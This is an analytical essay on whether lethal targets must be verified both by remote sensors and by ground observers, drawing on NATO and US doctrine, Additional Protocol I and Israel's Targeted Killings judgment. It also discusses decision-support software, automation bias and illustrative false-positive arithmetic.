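# Checking lethal targets twice, by remote sensors and by people on the ground

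## What the two checks are and what the second one adds

Target verification means establishing, before an attack, that the law permits a strike on a particular person or object. A remote check relies on satellite or drone imagery, intercepted signals, stored intelligence, or software that analyses any of these. A ground check relies on a person near enough to observe the target directly, such as a soldier, a member of a partner force, or an informant. Militaries use one check for some strikes and both for others.

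Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armies may attack in war. Human rights law protects individuals against the state and, among other things, forbids arbitrary killing. No treaty explicitly requires a process that combines a remote check, a ground check and a human decision. Humanitarian law does require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, where "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Anyone who claims that this duty requires a two-stage process has to argue for it.

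A second check should catch false positives, which are civilians or civilian objects that the first check wrongly classed as military targets. A stricter check usually spares more civilians but also lets more real targets go.

### A strike with days to plan

Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. If the army has days to prepare, it can use deliberate targeting, the procedure for targets planned in advance. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, its 2021 joint targeting doctrine, divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, an analysis of which weapons or other means would work, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and an assessment afterwards.

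Most of the verification happens in target development. Analysts record what the warehouse is, where it stands, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. Intelligence staff check the file for accuracy, a step NATO calls quality control. A validation board, supported by legal advisers, then decides whether the warehouse serves the commander's aims and whether attacking it would be lawful. If it passes, it goes onto a target list. If it turns out to be a clinic, it belongs on the no-strike list, which covers places the military's forces must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. The commander later approves a prioritized list, which works as an order to attack.

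Positive identification comes just before the attack. It is the military standard of reasonable certainty that the object in view is a valid military target. The NATO definition has two components, function and location. The crew must know both what the object is and that it is the intended target.

A remote check can happen at nearly every step in this sequence. A ground check can happen twice, as a report in the target file and as a last look before the strike, but the doctrine has no dedicated step for it. NATO's definition of positive identification allows visual recognition, electronic systems, friend-or-foe transponders and biometric devices, and does not require anyone to be near the warehouse. People make decisions at validation, at the commander's approval, and at the end, when those carrying out the attack should cancel or suspend it if the objective turns out not to be military.

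Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes the targeting cycle as a series of filters that progressively narrow a pool of candidates. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria among them. Most of these filters test something other than whether there are rockets in the warehouse. The lawyer, the weapons specialist and the commander may all work from the same line in the same file, and if that line is wrong, the strike will hit the wrong building even if each of them does a careful job.

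### A strike with minutes

Suppose three trucks leave the warehouse at dusk. Planning a day's air operations usually takes 72 to 96 hours, according to the 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and the trucks will be gone long before that. A force would use dynamic targeting for them, the procedure for targets that it finds during an operation and strikes within minutes or hours. Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in whether there is time to put the target into a plan. *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, an older U.S. Air Force text, calls it a mistake to think that the deliberate method is for buildings and the dynamic one for vehicles.

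Dynamic targeting has six steps in American doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

1. Find: a sensor detects the trucks, and staff judge them worth a closer look.
2. Fix: operators turn more sensors on the trucks to confirm what and where they are, and estimate how long the chance to strike will last.
3. Track: the sensors stay on them. If they lose the trucks, staff may have to repeat the fix, and possibly the find as well.
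4. Target: staff go through the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians, choose a weapon, and obtain approval.
5. Engage: someone confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the crew.
6. Assess: sensors return to record the result.

It is hard to fully accept the Air Force's view that this differs from deliberate targeting only in timing. According to American joint doctrine from 2018, which Sari cites, staff might not characterize such targets in the same detail before a strike. The Air Force itself warns that faster decisions bring more risk, and lists danger to non-combatants among the things a commander must weigh against losing the target. Steps can also merge. When an armed drone finds the trucks, its crew may complete the find and fix steps almost at once, then move to attack without lengthy coordination. The crew has then followed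 every step in the doctrine, but has used one camera to detect, identify and finally confirm the target, with no second source.

This sequence can also include a ground check. If the trucks were not in the crew's orders at take-off, the crew may need clearance from outside the operations centre, which forward air controllers can give. US and NATO forces now call them joint terminal attack controllers, or ground controllers for short. They are qualified soldiers who direct aircraft onto targets near friendly troops. But the Air Force also allows clearance from airborne controllers and radar aircraft, so a crew can be cleared without anyone near the trucks having looked at them. Some fighting falls outside both procedures. NATO's targeting process does not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, where soldiers respond to what is in front of them.

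### What each check can establish

A drone can circle a town for hours, an analyst can compare this week's satellite picture of a road with last month's, and an intercept station can log phones across a district. None of this puts an observer in danger. But these sensors only record appearance, position and signals, from which the analyst has to infer how a place or object is being used.

Identifying a tank or a missile launcher as a military target takes little inference. A building takes much more, because buildings usually become military targets through what people do inside them. NATO gives the example of an empty hospital that the enemy has turned into a command post. It can become a lawful target, but if it still treats patients, it keeps its protection. The roof looks the same from above in either case. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position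 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), identifies the same difficulty for weapons that choose targets by sensor, because a general target profile is poor at capturing the contextual cues that show whether an object is in military use. People are even harder to assess because their status can change quickly, such as when a fighter surrenders.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story produced with the AI Now Institute, illustrates how heavily a targeting judgement can rely on inference, though it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Software flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a message whose machine translation includes the words "launching soon". The phone's registered owner has a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough for the system to class him as an enemy fighter. An analyst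 has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. A drone then films people loading what the software labels as boxes or crates. The analyst concludes that they probably hold materiel linked to recent attacks, although none of the several sources has established what is inside.

Adding more sensors provides limited help. Sari describes Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a particular address. Such a match corroborates the phone's location, but it doesn't establish whether the person carrying it is a fighter or whether the same person still has it.

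Someone at the warehouse gate can settle such questions by reading the markings on a crate, noticing that the night watchman's children sleep in the back room, or recognising the driver. But ground checks can also fail. The observer may be watching the wrong gate. A soldier under fire may know which window the shots came from but not who else is in the house. An informant may want money or want a neighbour dead, and a partner force may have its own reasons for naming a village. Deciding whether to believe them takes qualitative judgment, which Sari considers difficult to automate. Getting a person close enough to check can also get that person killed, which is why many strikes are carried out from the air.

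The second check also requires more than presence on the ground. A soldier two kilometres away who cannot see the target and relays what the drone crew told him is only repeating the remote check.

### Deciding and verifying, with software in between

Verifying a target means finding out what it is, while approving a strike means using authority to decide that the target is worth attacking now, with this weapon, at this risk. The same person may do both, but an approval adds nothing to the verification unless the approver tests the evidence. Sari breaks verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target in law, and tying all of this to the individual person or object about to be struck. A commander who reads "rocket store, high confidence" and signs has done none of these, even though a human has made the decision.

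The phrase "human in the loop" means only that a person must approve an attack before it proceeds. It doesn't specify what that person knows or how long they have to decide. They may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without testing it against other evidence.

A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. For example, Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite imagery. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It matches heat, shape, movement or other signals to a stored profile, and as the ICRC points out, the user cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition includes some old and simple weapons,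 such as mines, and certain ship defences against incoming missiles. Either kind of system can work without artificial intelligence, and using it does not make a weapon autonomous. A decision-support system may even send its output directly to a weapon, but the ICRC does not count the result as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision to attack.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, places autonomous weapons in the execution phase of the targeting cycle and decision-support systems across several phases. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the attack can follow at once, whereas a decision-support system's error causes harm only if people act on it. That leaves an interval in which someone could request a ground check. Blanchard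 and Bruun add that the distinction between the two kinds of system blurs in practice, and that the human can become a passive approver of the machine's recommendations. In that case the chance to check still exists formally, but it no longer stops many errors.

An autonomous weapon leaves little time between selecting a target and attacking it. Soldiers can search an area and confirm that no civilians are there before activating the weapon, but they cannot check the particular target because the weapon has not selected it yet. Checking each target twice therefore makes most sense when people carry out the attack, with or without advice from software.

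### What a two-stage process needs

Neither doctrine sets out a combined remote and ground check as a standard procedure. The requirements below follow from what such a process would have to accomplish. If any one of them is missing, both checks can confirm a target and still miss the error.

Both reports have to be current. A target file may have been accurate when analysts built it, but the rockets may have been moved since. The American rule for moving targets requires forces to fix a target's position again if they lose track of it. A natural counterpart for buildings is that somebody has to look again once the last observation is older than the time it takes to empty or fill the place. No-strike lists also have to be current, because they protect a new clinic only after someone has added it.

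The observer must be able to see both the target and the feature that makes it military, which for the warehouse is its contents. A view of the outside from across the street adds little to a good drone picture.

The checks must be independent, meaning that they share neither a source nor an assumption, so that an error in one does not recur in the other. A shared source is fairly easy to spot once someone asks. If an informant's tip sent the drone to the warehouse, a second call to the same informant confirms nothing. Shared assumptions are harder to spot. An observer ordered to "confirm the rocket store" already expects rockets and will mistake long crates for them. Asking the observer what is in the building, without giving the expected answer, takes very little effort and preserves much of the second check's value.

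Someone then has to confirm that both reports refer to the same object. Drone crews work in coordinates, while people on the ground use descriptions such as "the white building past the mosque". If the two reports accurately describe two different white buildings, the strike can hit the wrong one. Measuring coordinates precisely is also specialist work. In 2021 NATO noted that it could not itself measure target coordinates to the required standard and relied on member states to do it.

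The ground observer, or whoever receives the observer's report, also needs the authority to refuse a strike. A ground controller can stop an aircraft from attacking by withholding clearance, but an informant who answers a question by phone may never learn what the question was for. The U.S. Air Force recommends delegating engagement authority to the command post with the best information about the situation. The same reasoning supports giving the person with the best view at least the power to halt an attack.

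Last, the process needs a rule, set in advance, for when the two checks disagree. Without one, if the drone crew sees a rocket store and the soldier sees a furniture depot, someone under time pressure will choose the more convenient report. The cautious rule is to hold fire and look again. NATO doctrine already leans that way for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, since in case of doubt it presumes that they are not contributing to military action. It is harder to decide what to do when there is no ground observer. A strict process would forbid the strike, while a looser one would require the second check only where feasible. The effect of the looser rule would depend almost entirely on who decides what is feasible, and how quickly.

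### The value of independence, in invented numbers

The figures here are made up to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates for any real system.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate objects, 200 are military and 800 are civilian. A remote check correctly flags 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 10% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 180 military and 80 civilian objects, so 31% of the flagged objects are civilian. That share is higher than the 10% error rate for civilian objects because the set contains four times as many civilian objects as military ones.

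Now send an independent ground check, with the same error rates, to the 260 objects on the list. It keeps 162 of the 180 military objects and 8 of the 80 civilian ones. The list is now 95% military. In general, if a share *m* of the candidates is military, and the two checks have catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the military share after both checks is

*m c*₁*c*₂ / (*m c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *m*) *f*₁*f*₂).

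The second check helps because the false-alarm rates multiply, and 10% of 10% is 1%. But the ground check also rejects 18 real targets on top of the 20 that the remote check missed, and some of those may go on to kill people. In this example, the army gives up one military target for every four civilian objects that the ground check spares.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose the ground check repeats the remote error for half of the 80 false positives, perhaps because the observer had already heard what the drone crew thought. Those 40 pass. Of the other 40, the ground check wrongly passes 10%, or 4. The list then holds 162 military and 44 civilian objects, so it is 79% military. The army still loses 18 real targets, but now spares only two civilian objects for each target lost. Other degrees of repetition give the following results.

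| Share of remote false positives that the ground check repeats | Military objects left | Civilian objects left | Military share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| A tenth | 162 | about 15 | 91% |
| A quarter | 162 | 26 | 86% |
| Half | 162 | 44 | 79% |
| All | 162 | 80 | 67% |

The result in the last row is slightly worse than with no ground check, because the ground check removes real targets and no civilian objects. If the ground check repeats even a tenth of the first check's errors, the number of civilian objects left on the list nearly doubles.

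The two checks probably can't be fully independent, because some civilian objects look military from both the air and the ground. A lorry carrying long pipes may fool both a drone crew and a soldier at the roadside, even if they have never spoken. Using separate sources makes independent errors more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so the 95% is best read as an upper limit for checks of this quality.

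The result also depends heavily on the share of candidates that are military. If only 50 of the 1,000 were military, the same remote check would produce a list that was 32% military. An independent ground check would raise that to 81%, but one that repeated half of the remote check's errors would raise it only to 44%. Software makes it easy for an army to consider more candidates, but the added candidates will usually be less likely to be military. The army then depends more on the ground check and has more objects to visit.

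All of this assumes that a strike requires both checks to agree. Suppose the army instead runs both checks on all 1,000 original candidates and attacks whatever either one flags. It will strike 198 of the 200 military objects, but also 152 civilian ones. Only 57% of the objects it strikes will be military, well below the share with the remote check alone.

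## The duty to verify a target in Additional Protocol I

Whether an army must check a target a second time depends mainly on Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty adopted in 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. The article requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it is neither civilian nor specially protected, as a working hospital is, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it.

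An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a warehouse usually qualifies only by its use, such as storing rockets, and becomes civilian again once the rockets are permanently removed. An attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces and of organized armed groups, but civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC would limit attacks on members of armed groups to those with a continuous combat function, so an attacker would have to verify what a member does as well as whether he belongs. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject this restriction.

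The clause applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafters disagreed about who these people were. Switzerland and Austria thought that only high commands could realistically carry out such duties. According to Sari, most states now read the phrase more broadly. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. By that test the duty would cover a drone crew free to take another look, and probably a ground controller who can withhold clearance, but not an informant.

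Several states that carry out many air strikes never joined the Protocol. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, counted 173 parties, not including the United States, Israel, Turkey or Iran. These states are bound by customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the duty to verify as Rule 16 and applies it to civil wars too, although the treaty rules for civil wars contain nothing on precautions in attack. A U.S. Air Force pamphlet of 1976 already used the clause's exact wording. The United States disputes the word "feasible", preferring "practicable", and judges commanders by what was reasonable. Sassòli and Quintin think "feasible" demands more, but concede that actual practice can hardly show which word is part of customary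 law.

### From "ensure" to "everything feasible"

The ICRC first proposed a stricter rule in its draft rules of 1958, which required attackers to make sure that their objectives were military and "duly identified". At a conference of government experts in 1971, critics objected that this placed too heavy a burden on commanders who lacked the intelligence to be certain. Sari has traced this point through the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) and the accompanying commentary. The draft article set out two versions side by side, under which planners either "shall ensure" that they have identified their objectives as military or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it.

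At the diplomatic conference that followed, the United Kingdom rejected "shall ensure" as an unrealistic absolute obligation. Belgium borrowed the civil law distinction between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to use certain means, and argued that precautions could only be a duty of means. The delegates settled on "everything feasible". An attacker who hits a clinic after a diligent search has therefore not broken this particular rule, but one who never checked may have broken it even if the building turns out to contain rockets.

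The 1973 commentary also listed ways to identify targets, including land and aerial reconnaissance, by human or technical means. It ruled out an attack when the attacker knew nothing about whether there was a military objective or where it was. The commentary did not require armies to combine these methods, though supporters of two checks may cite it for listing ground and aerial observation together. It also explained a draft that the states later changed. The ICRC told the conference that it had deliberately chosen flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise to suit its own forces. Afghanistan regretted that commanders in the field would get no more specific guidance.

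### What counts as feasible

The accepted definition of "feasible" depends on the circumstances at the time, so applying it mostly means weighing a list of factors. The British manual's list includes the importance of the target, the urgency of the situation, the intelligence about present and future use, the terrain, weather and light, the nearness of civilians, and the risk to the commander's own troops under each option. Under New Zealand's manual, which comes closer to addressing the choice between checks, a commander is to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable the existing information is, and how much risk the force would run to gather more.

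A rich army can feasibly do more to verify a target than a poor one. Sassòli and Quintin quote the lawyer Kimberley Trapp, who argues that a party with better technology cannot limit itself to the precautions available to its less advanced enemy. They add that drones have raised the expectation that attackers will obtain precise information. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019) compares American, British and German practice and argues that technology has tightened the standard of intelligence over two decades without making it clear. This does not necessarily strengthen the case for a ground check. Better cameras raise what the law requires of the remote check, but they also let a planner argue that the drone has already supplied the information a patrol would have found.

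In 2000, a committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign made the best-known attempt to turn the duty into practical instructions for commanders. Under paragraph 29 of its report, a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations. The commander and the aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to use and how. The committee added that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

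Paragraph 29 is good authority for the view that verification has to be organized in advance, but poor authority for a ground check, because it mentions only technical means for the identification itself and leaves the choice among resources to the people conducting the attack. Elsewhere in the report, as Sassòli and Quintin recount, the committee concluded that flying lower would have improved the chances of avoiding one of the campaign's worst errors, in which NATO aircraft mistook Kosovo Albanian refugees for a military convoy and bombed them. That conclusion supports checking from closer range, but still remotely.

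### The four elements of verification

The four elements of verification are Sari's own reading of the clause, which expressly mentions only the legal characterization. He derives the other three from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and state practice.

Verification starts with gathering information, because verifying a statement means establishing it by evidence. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. These sources can include an intercepted call, a satellite image and a shepherd's report.

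Assessing reliability is a separate task, because even a large file can be wrong throughout. The U.S. Defense Department's law of war manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions. A manual on air and missile warfare, drafted by a group of experts convened at Harvard, calls for sufficiently recent and reliable sources and warns about enemy disinformation. In the warehouse case, someone should ask at this stage whether the informant has ever been inside.

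Legal characterization means applying the definition of a military objective to the facts. An analyst can get this wrong even when every fact is right. For example, an analyst may know that fighters slept in a warehouse last winter and wrongly conclude that the army may bomb it today.

Individuation, in Sari's term, means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the evidence concerns. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle on the screen is one and not a lorry. Norway's manual requires planners of an attack on a person to locate "the right person". International judges have also been unwilling to accept general descriptions. In *Strugar*, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none, so a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside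 the walls did not help the defence. In *Dragomir Milošević*, its appeals judges refused to accept that the kind of area in which attacks took place made them lawful.

Both a ground observer and a drone can contribute to gathering information, to testing what others have gathered, and to individuation. These elements describe what an attacker has to establish, but do not specify where the observer must be. Neither does the legal scholar Ian Henderson's description of verification as a two-stage process of gathering information and then assessing it. A planner who gathers only drone footage and evaluates it carefully has completed both stages, even if no one has gone near the target.

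Military procedure does not guarantee that all four elements are checked either. NATO's validation board may review a target weeks before the strike, working from a target folder that Sari calls an intelligence construct. Positive identification just before the attack links the folder to the real object. But Merel Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, observes that a crew may make a formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that provides no information on whether the object is a lawful target.

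### Why the duty runs until the attack

A target's status can change after planners have checked it, so the information has to stay current. The British manual requires commanders to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not satisfy the duty to verify it. Norway also requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

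The ICRC takes the same position in its 2026 paper. In the passage that Sari quotes, it requires attackers to use information "collected and analysed up to the launch of the attack" and says that instructions issued beforehand will not be sufficient precautions on their own. Sari concludes that the duty also continues after an operator activates an autonomous weapon, because the weapon has not yet selected its target.

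How recent the information is matters as much for ground checks as for imagery. In an example from Schmitt and Schauss, live drone video of an insurgent commander entering a building creates more certainty than a human source's report, made several days earlier, that the commander would be there. A person on the ground may see more, but the law gives that person's account no special weight once it is out of date.

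### How certain an attacker has to be

Even a full effort to verify a target can leave doubt, which the Protocol addresses in two further provisions. Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The United States denies that either provision is customary law, while Schmitt and Schauss think both are. Sassòli and Quintin agree with the United States about objects, but insist that an attacker in genuine doubt must still do everything feasible to resolve it.

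Neither article fixes how much doubt is too much. States and the ICRC have filled the gap differently, as Sari's survey shows.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Even slight doubt calls for more information and, if need be, further reconnaissance |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
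| United Kingdom | Only substantial doubt earns the benefit of the doubt |
| United States | Honest, good-faith belief; mere speculation is not enough |

The ICRC commentary's sentence on "slight doubt" can be read as requiring an attacker who has slight doubt to seek more information, where feasible. A different standard would then govern whether to fire on the basis of that information. Critics instead treat slight doubt as a threshold for firing and call it unrealistic. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), in *Precision and Balance in Targeting*, object that slight doubt will almost always exist where insurgents hide among civilians.

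The invented figures used earlier for the value of a second check illustrate the gap between these standards. In that example, 69% of the objects on the list produced by the remote check alone were military. If nothing distinguished one object from another, Norway's standard, read literally, would allow an attack on all of them, though nearly a third were civilian. "Reasonable certainty" has no agreed percentage, but 69% seems too low. The independent ground check raised the figure to 95%. An army held to a stricter standard will therefore need a second source of some kind more often.

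Schmitt and Schauss reject the search for a single threshold. They argue that the certainty required should fall as the military value of the target rises, and should rise with the harm that a mistake would do. In their formula an attack is lawful when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the identification is right, whether the weapon will destroy the target, and whether its destruction will produce the wider effect that the attacker wants. The probability of unintended harm depends on whether the identification is wrong and whether the weapon will destroy what it hits. A simplified case shows how the scale slides. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right, *A* the military value of the target and *H* the harm if it is wrong. If the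 weapon works equally well either way and destroying the right target is sure to bring the effect, the attack passes when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*A* + *H*).

The attacker needs to be more than 50% sure when the harm and the military value are equal, more than 80% sure when the harm would be four times the military value, and more than 20% sure when the military value is four times the harm.

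Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically, call their ideas tentative, and accept that speculation can never justify an attack. Still, the last figure would permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. The minimum proposed by Adil Haque, a legal philosopher whose work they discuss, fits the text of Article 50 better. Haque also lets the required certainty vary, but never below a reasonable belief, for which the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not.

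Under either approach, a ground check matters most when the evidence is close to the threshold for attack, because one more report can then change the decision. It also follows that less valuable targets require more certainty, and so more checking. An army short of observers will be tempted to send them to the more valuable targets instead.

Military orders often require more certainty than the law does. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, and American rules of engagement have long required positive identification. Schmitt and Schauss regard such standards as policy, not law. A government's order to check every target both from the air and on the ground does not show that Article 57 requires it.

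### Whether "everything feasible" includes a ground check

The argument for a ground check rests on the word "everything" in the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Under that wording, an attacker may not stop at a merely adequate method when a further check is feasible. If a patrol can see into a targeted warehouse, has a working radio and would run little risk by looking, asking the patrol is feasible, and a planner who does not ask has not done everything feasible.

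Doubt about a target strengthens the case for checking it again. The ICRC commentary calls for further reconnaissance when there is doubt, and Spanish doctrine treats doubt as a reason to seek more information before an attack. Sassòli and Quintin go further, arguing that someone who attacks despite his own doubts, when he could have verified the target, deliberately launches an indiscriminate attack. When a building is a military target only because of how it is used, the remaining doubt is often about what is inside, which more video of the roof will not resolve.

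Denmark's manual comes nearest to requiring two checks. It calls for multiple and preferably independent types of information behind a target, and extends verification to anything that could clarify the status of the specific person or object. A person at the gate provides a new type of information, not more of the same type, as a second drone would. Together, these points support a conditional duty to consult a reliable observer when remote sensors leave real doubt about how a place is used and the observer could resolve that doubt in time and at acceptable risk. Failing to do so would breach Article 57.

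Nothing in the Protocol singles out the observer on the ground. The duty is one of conduct, and the attacker chooses the means. Schmitt and Widmar point out that a commander whose drones are needed elsewhere may rely on a soldier with binoculars or night-vision goggles. Presumably a commander may also use a drone in place of a soldier. Denmark's standard does not clearly require a ground observer either, since an intercepted call and an aerial photograph are different types of information and may be quite independent, yet both are remote. The Danish rule therefore supports independence much more than it supports presence on the ground. It also comes from one state's manual and is qualified by the word "preferably".

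Schmitt and Widmar's main example shows why independent sources matter. A vetted informant reports that an al-Qaeda leader in an Afghan village often walks between two houses and wears a red and white headscarf that local people do not wear. Intercepted signals confirm that the leader is in the village. A drone crew then finds and follows a man in such a scarf between the same two houses. Schmitt and Widmar think a reasonable attacker would probably strike, although another man could be wearing a similar scarf. The signals only place the leader in the village, and the drone crew picked out the man on the screen using the informant's description. If the informant was wrong about the scarf, the crew would repeat his mistake. A villager who knew the leader's face could provide an independent identification.

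Whether a check is feasible depends partly on military considerations, including danger to the attacker's own troops. A commander need not, for example, send a patrol through a minefield to count crates. The United Kingdom has also declared that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation.

But excusing the check does not necessarily permit the attack. The British military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers, with whom Sassòli and Quintin agree, considered aircrew who judge it too dangerous to fly close enough to identify a target. He concluded that if the lack of verification creates a real danger to civilians, and no friendly forces are in immediate danger, the crew need not take the risk but should not attack. The same reasoning applies to a ground check that nobody can safely make. If the remote evidence is strong, the attack may go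 ahead without the ground check. If the evidence is weak and waiting endangers no one, a commander with good reason not to send a patrol still has no good reason to fire.

Despite the reply, the conditional duty still holds, but there is no general requirement to check every target on the ground. Human rights law may require more in some settings, and whether a person has to make the final decision is a separate dispute. Article 57 supports a ground check most strongly when an observer is already there, the doubt concerns something only an observer can see, and the attack can be delayed.

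### When the attacker creates the time pressure

The attacker often determines whether an attack can wait. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for UN talks, argues that a party may not create time pressure and then use it to excuse its failure to take precautions. The concern is software that speeds up targeting. One of its examples is ASGARD, a British prototype tried out in Estonia in 2025, whose promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

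The briefing's legal support is thin. Human Rights Watch cites the usual definition of feasibility and commentary on it. Its claim that self-imposed pressure is no excuse rests on one scholarly article about decision-support software, and it cites no treaty rule or judgment that decides the point. The wording also shifts from what a party "should not be able to" do to what "cannot" excuse it. The claim is an inference and should be judged on its reasoning.

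Some of that reasoning is strong. The duty falls on those who plan attacks, and they also decide how fast a campaign runs and how long each review lasts. If those decisions counted as part of the "circumstances", planners could reduce their own duty. A headquarters could allow twenty seconds per target and then argue that nothing more was feasible in that time. Under paragraph 29 of the Yugoslavia report, a commander has to set up an effective system for evaluating information, so he can hardly defend himself by saying that the system had no time to evaluate it.

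On the other hand, the definition of "feasible" refers to all the circumstances at the time, without distinguishing who caused them. These include military considerations, and speed can be one. Every attacker creates some time pressure by choosing to attack. An army may strike an air-defence network in a single night partly because the surviving batteries would shoot down its aircraft the next morning. Its commanders chose the deadline, but a slower plan would have led to deaths and perhaps failed. A rule that excluded all self-created pressure would rule out that operation as well as the twenty-second review.

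A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Time pressure should count to the extent that waiting would have harmed the attacker militarily, such as by letting the target escape, losing surprise or endangering troops. It should not count when waiting would only have slowed the process. After a strike, investigators would have to establish what caused the deadline. If the three trucks were about to disappear into a city, the crew had only minutes because the target could escape. But if the warehouse had been there for a month, and a reviewer had to approve it in three minutes because two hundred other files were waiting, more time was feasible, and perhaps so was a call to someone who could see inside.

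## The right to life and Israel's Targeted Killings judgment

Article 57 governs how hard an attacker must try to verify a target, but does not specify how good the evidence must be. Courts seldom get the chance to set that standard, because armies rarely disclose what they knew before a strike. The Supreme Court of Israel has come closest, in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), usually called the Targeted Killings judgment.

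During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israeli forces killed members of armed groups in the West Bank and Gaza under a policy the government called "targeted frustration". The targets were people it accused of planning, launching or carrying out attacks on Israelis. Two organisations, one Israeli and one Palestinian, asked the court whether the policy was legal. They said that by the end of 2005 it had killed close to 300 members of armed groups and about 150 civilians near them, and that more than thirty attempts had failed. These figures don't measure mistaken identity, because a strike that hits the intended person can also kill civilians nearby.

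Aharon Barak, who had just retired as the court's president, wrote the lead judgment. He held that the lawfulness of each killing depended on the facts of the strike, and so he refused to approve or forbid the policy as a whole.

### Why the army has to verify what a person does

The court first had to decide the targets' legal status. If they were enemy combatants, Israel could attack them for that reason alone. The government asked the court to recognise a further category, "unlawful combatants", whom Israel could attack like soldiers but would not have to treat as prisoners of war. The court found too little support for this category in existing law. It classed the targets as civilians, who lose their protection from attack only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities.

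This classification means the army has to find out more before it attacks. It has to know what a civilian does and whether he is still doing it, whereas with a soldier it only has to know that he is one.

Barak counted several activities as direct participation, which makes a person a target: carrying weapons to or from an attack, collecting intelligence on the army, driving fighters or their ammunition to the place of the fighting, and operating or supervising fighters' weapons. People who plan attacks or send others to commit them also take a direct part. People who sell fighters food or medicine, give them money or spread their propaganda do not, so they are not targets.

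The time limit is even harder to apply. The court rejected the government's argument that customary law contained no such limit. It held that someone who took part once and then broke with the group regains his protection. Someone who has made the group his "home" and commits one attack after another does not regain it in between, because the court regarded his rest as preparation for the next attack. The court left the many cases between these two examples to be decided individually. A few hours of drone video will rarely show whether a man has left an armed group or is only resting between attacks.

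### The conditions in paragraph 40

In paragraph 40 of the judgment, Barak required the army to have "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the person's identity and activity before any such attack. The army bears a heavy burden of proof, and if there is doubt, it must verify carefully before it attacks. Barak quoted the jurist Antonio Cassese, who warned that letting armies fire at civilians merely suspected of planning attacks would seriously undermine humanitarian law.

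The army also may not kill a person if it can use a less harmful means. If it can arrest, interrogate and try him, it should. The court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible, too dangerous for the soldiers, or more dangerous for bystanders than not attempting it. But the army must always consider arrest, and Barak thought it might be especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

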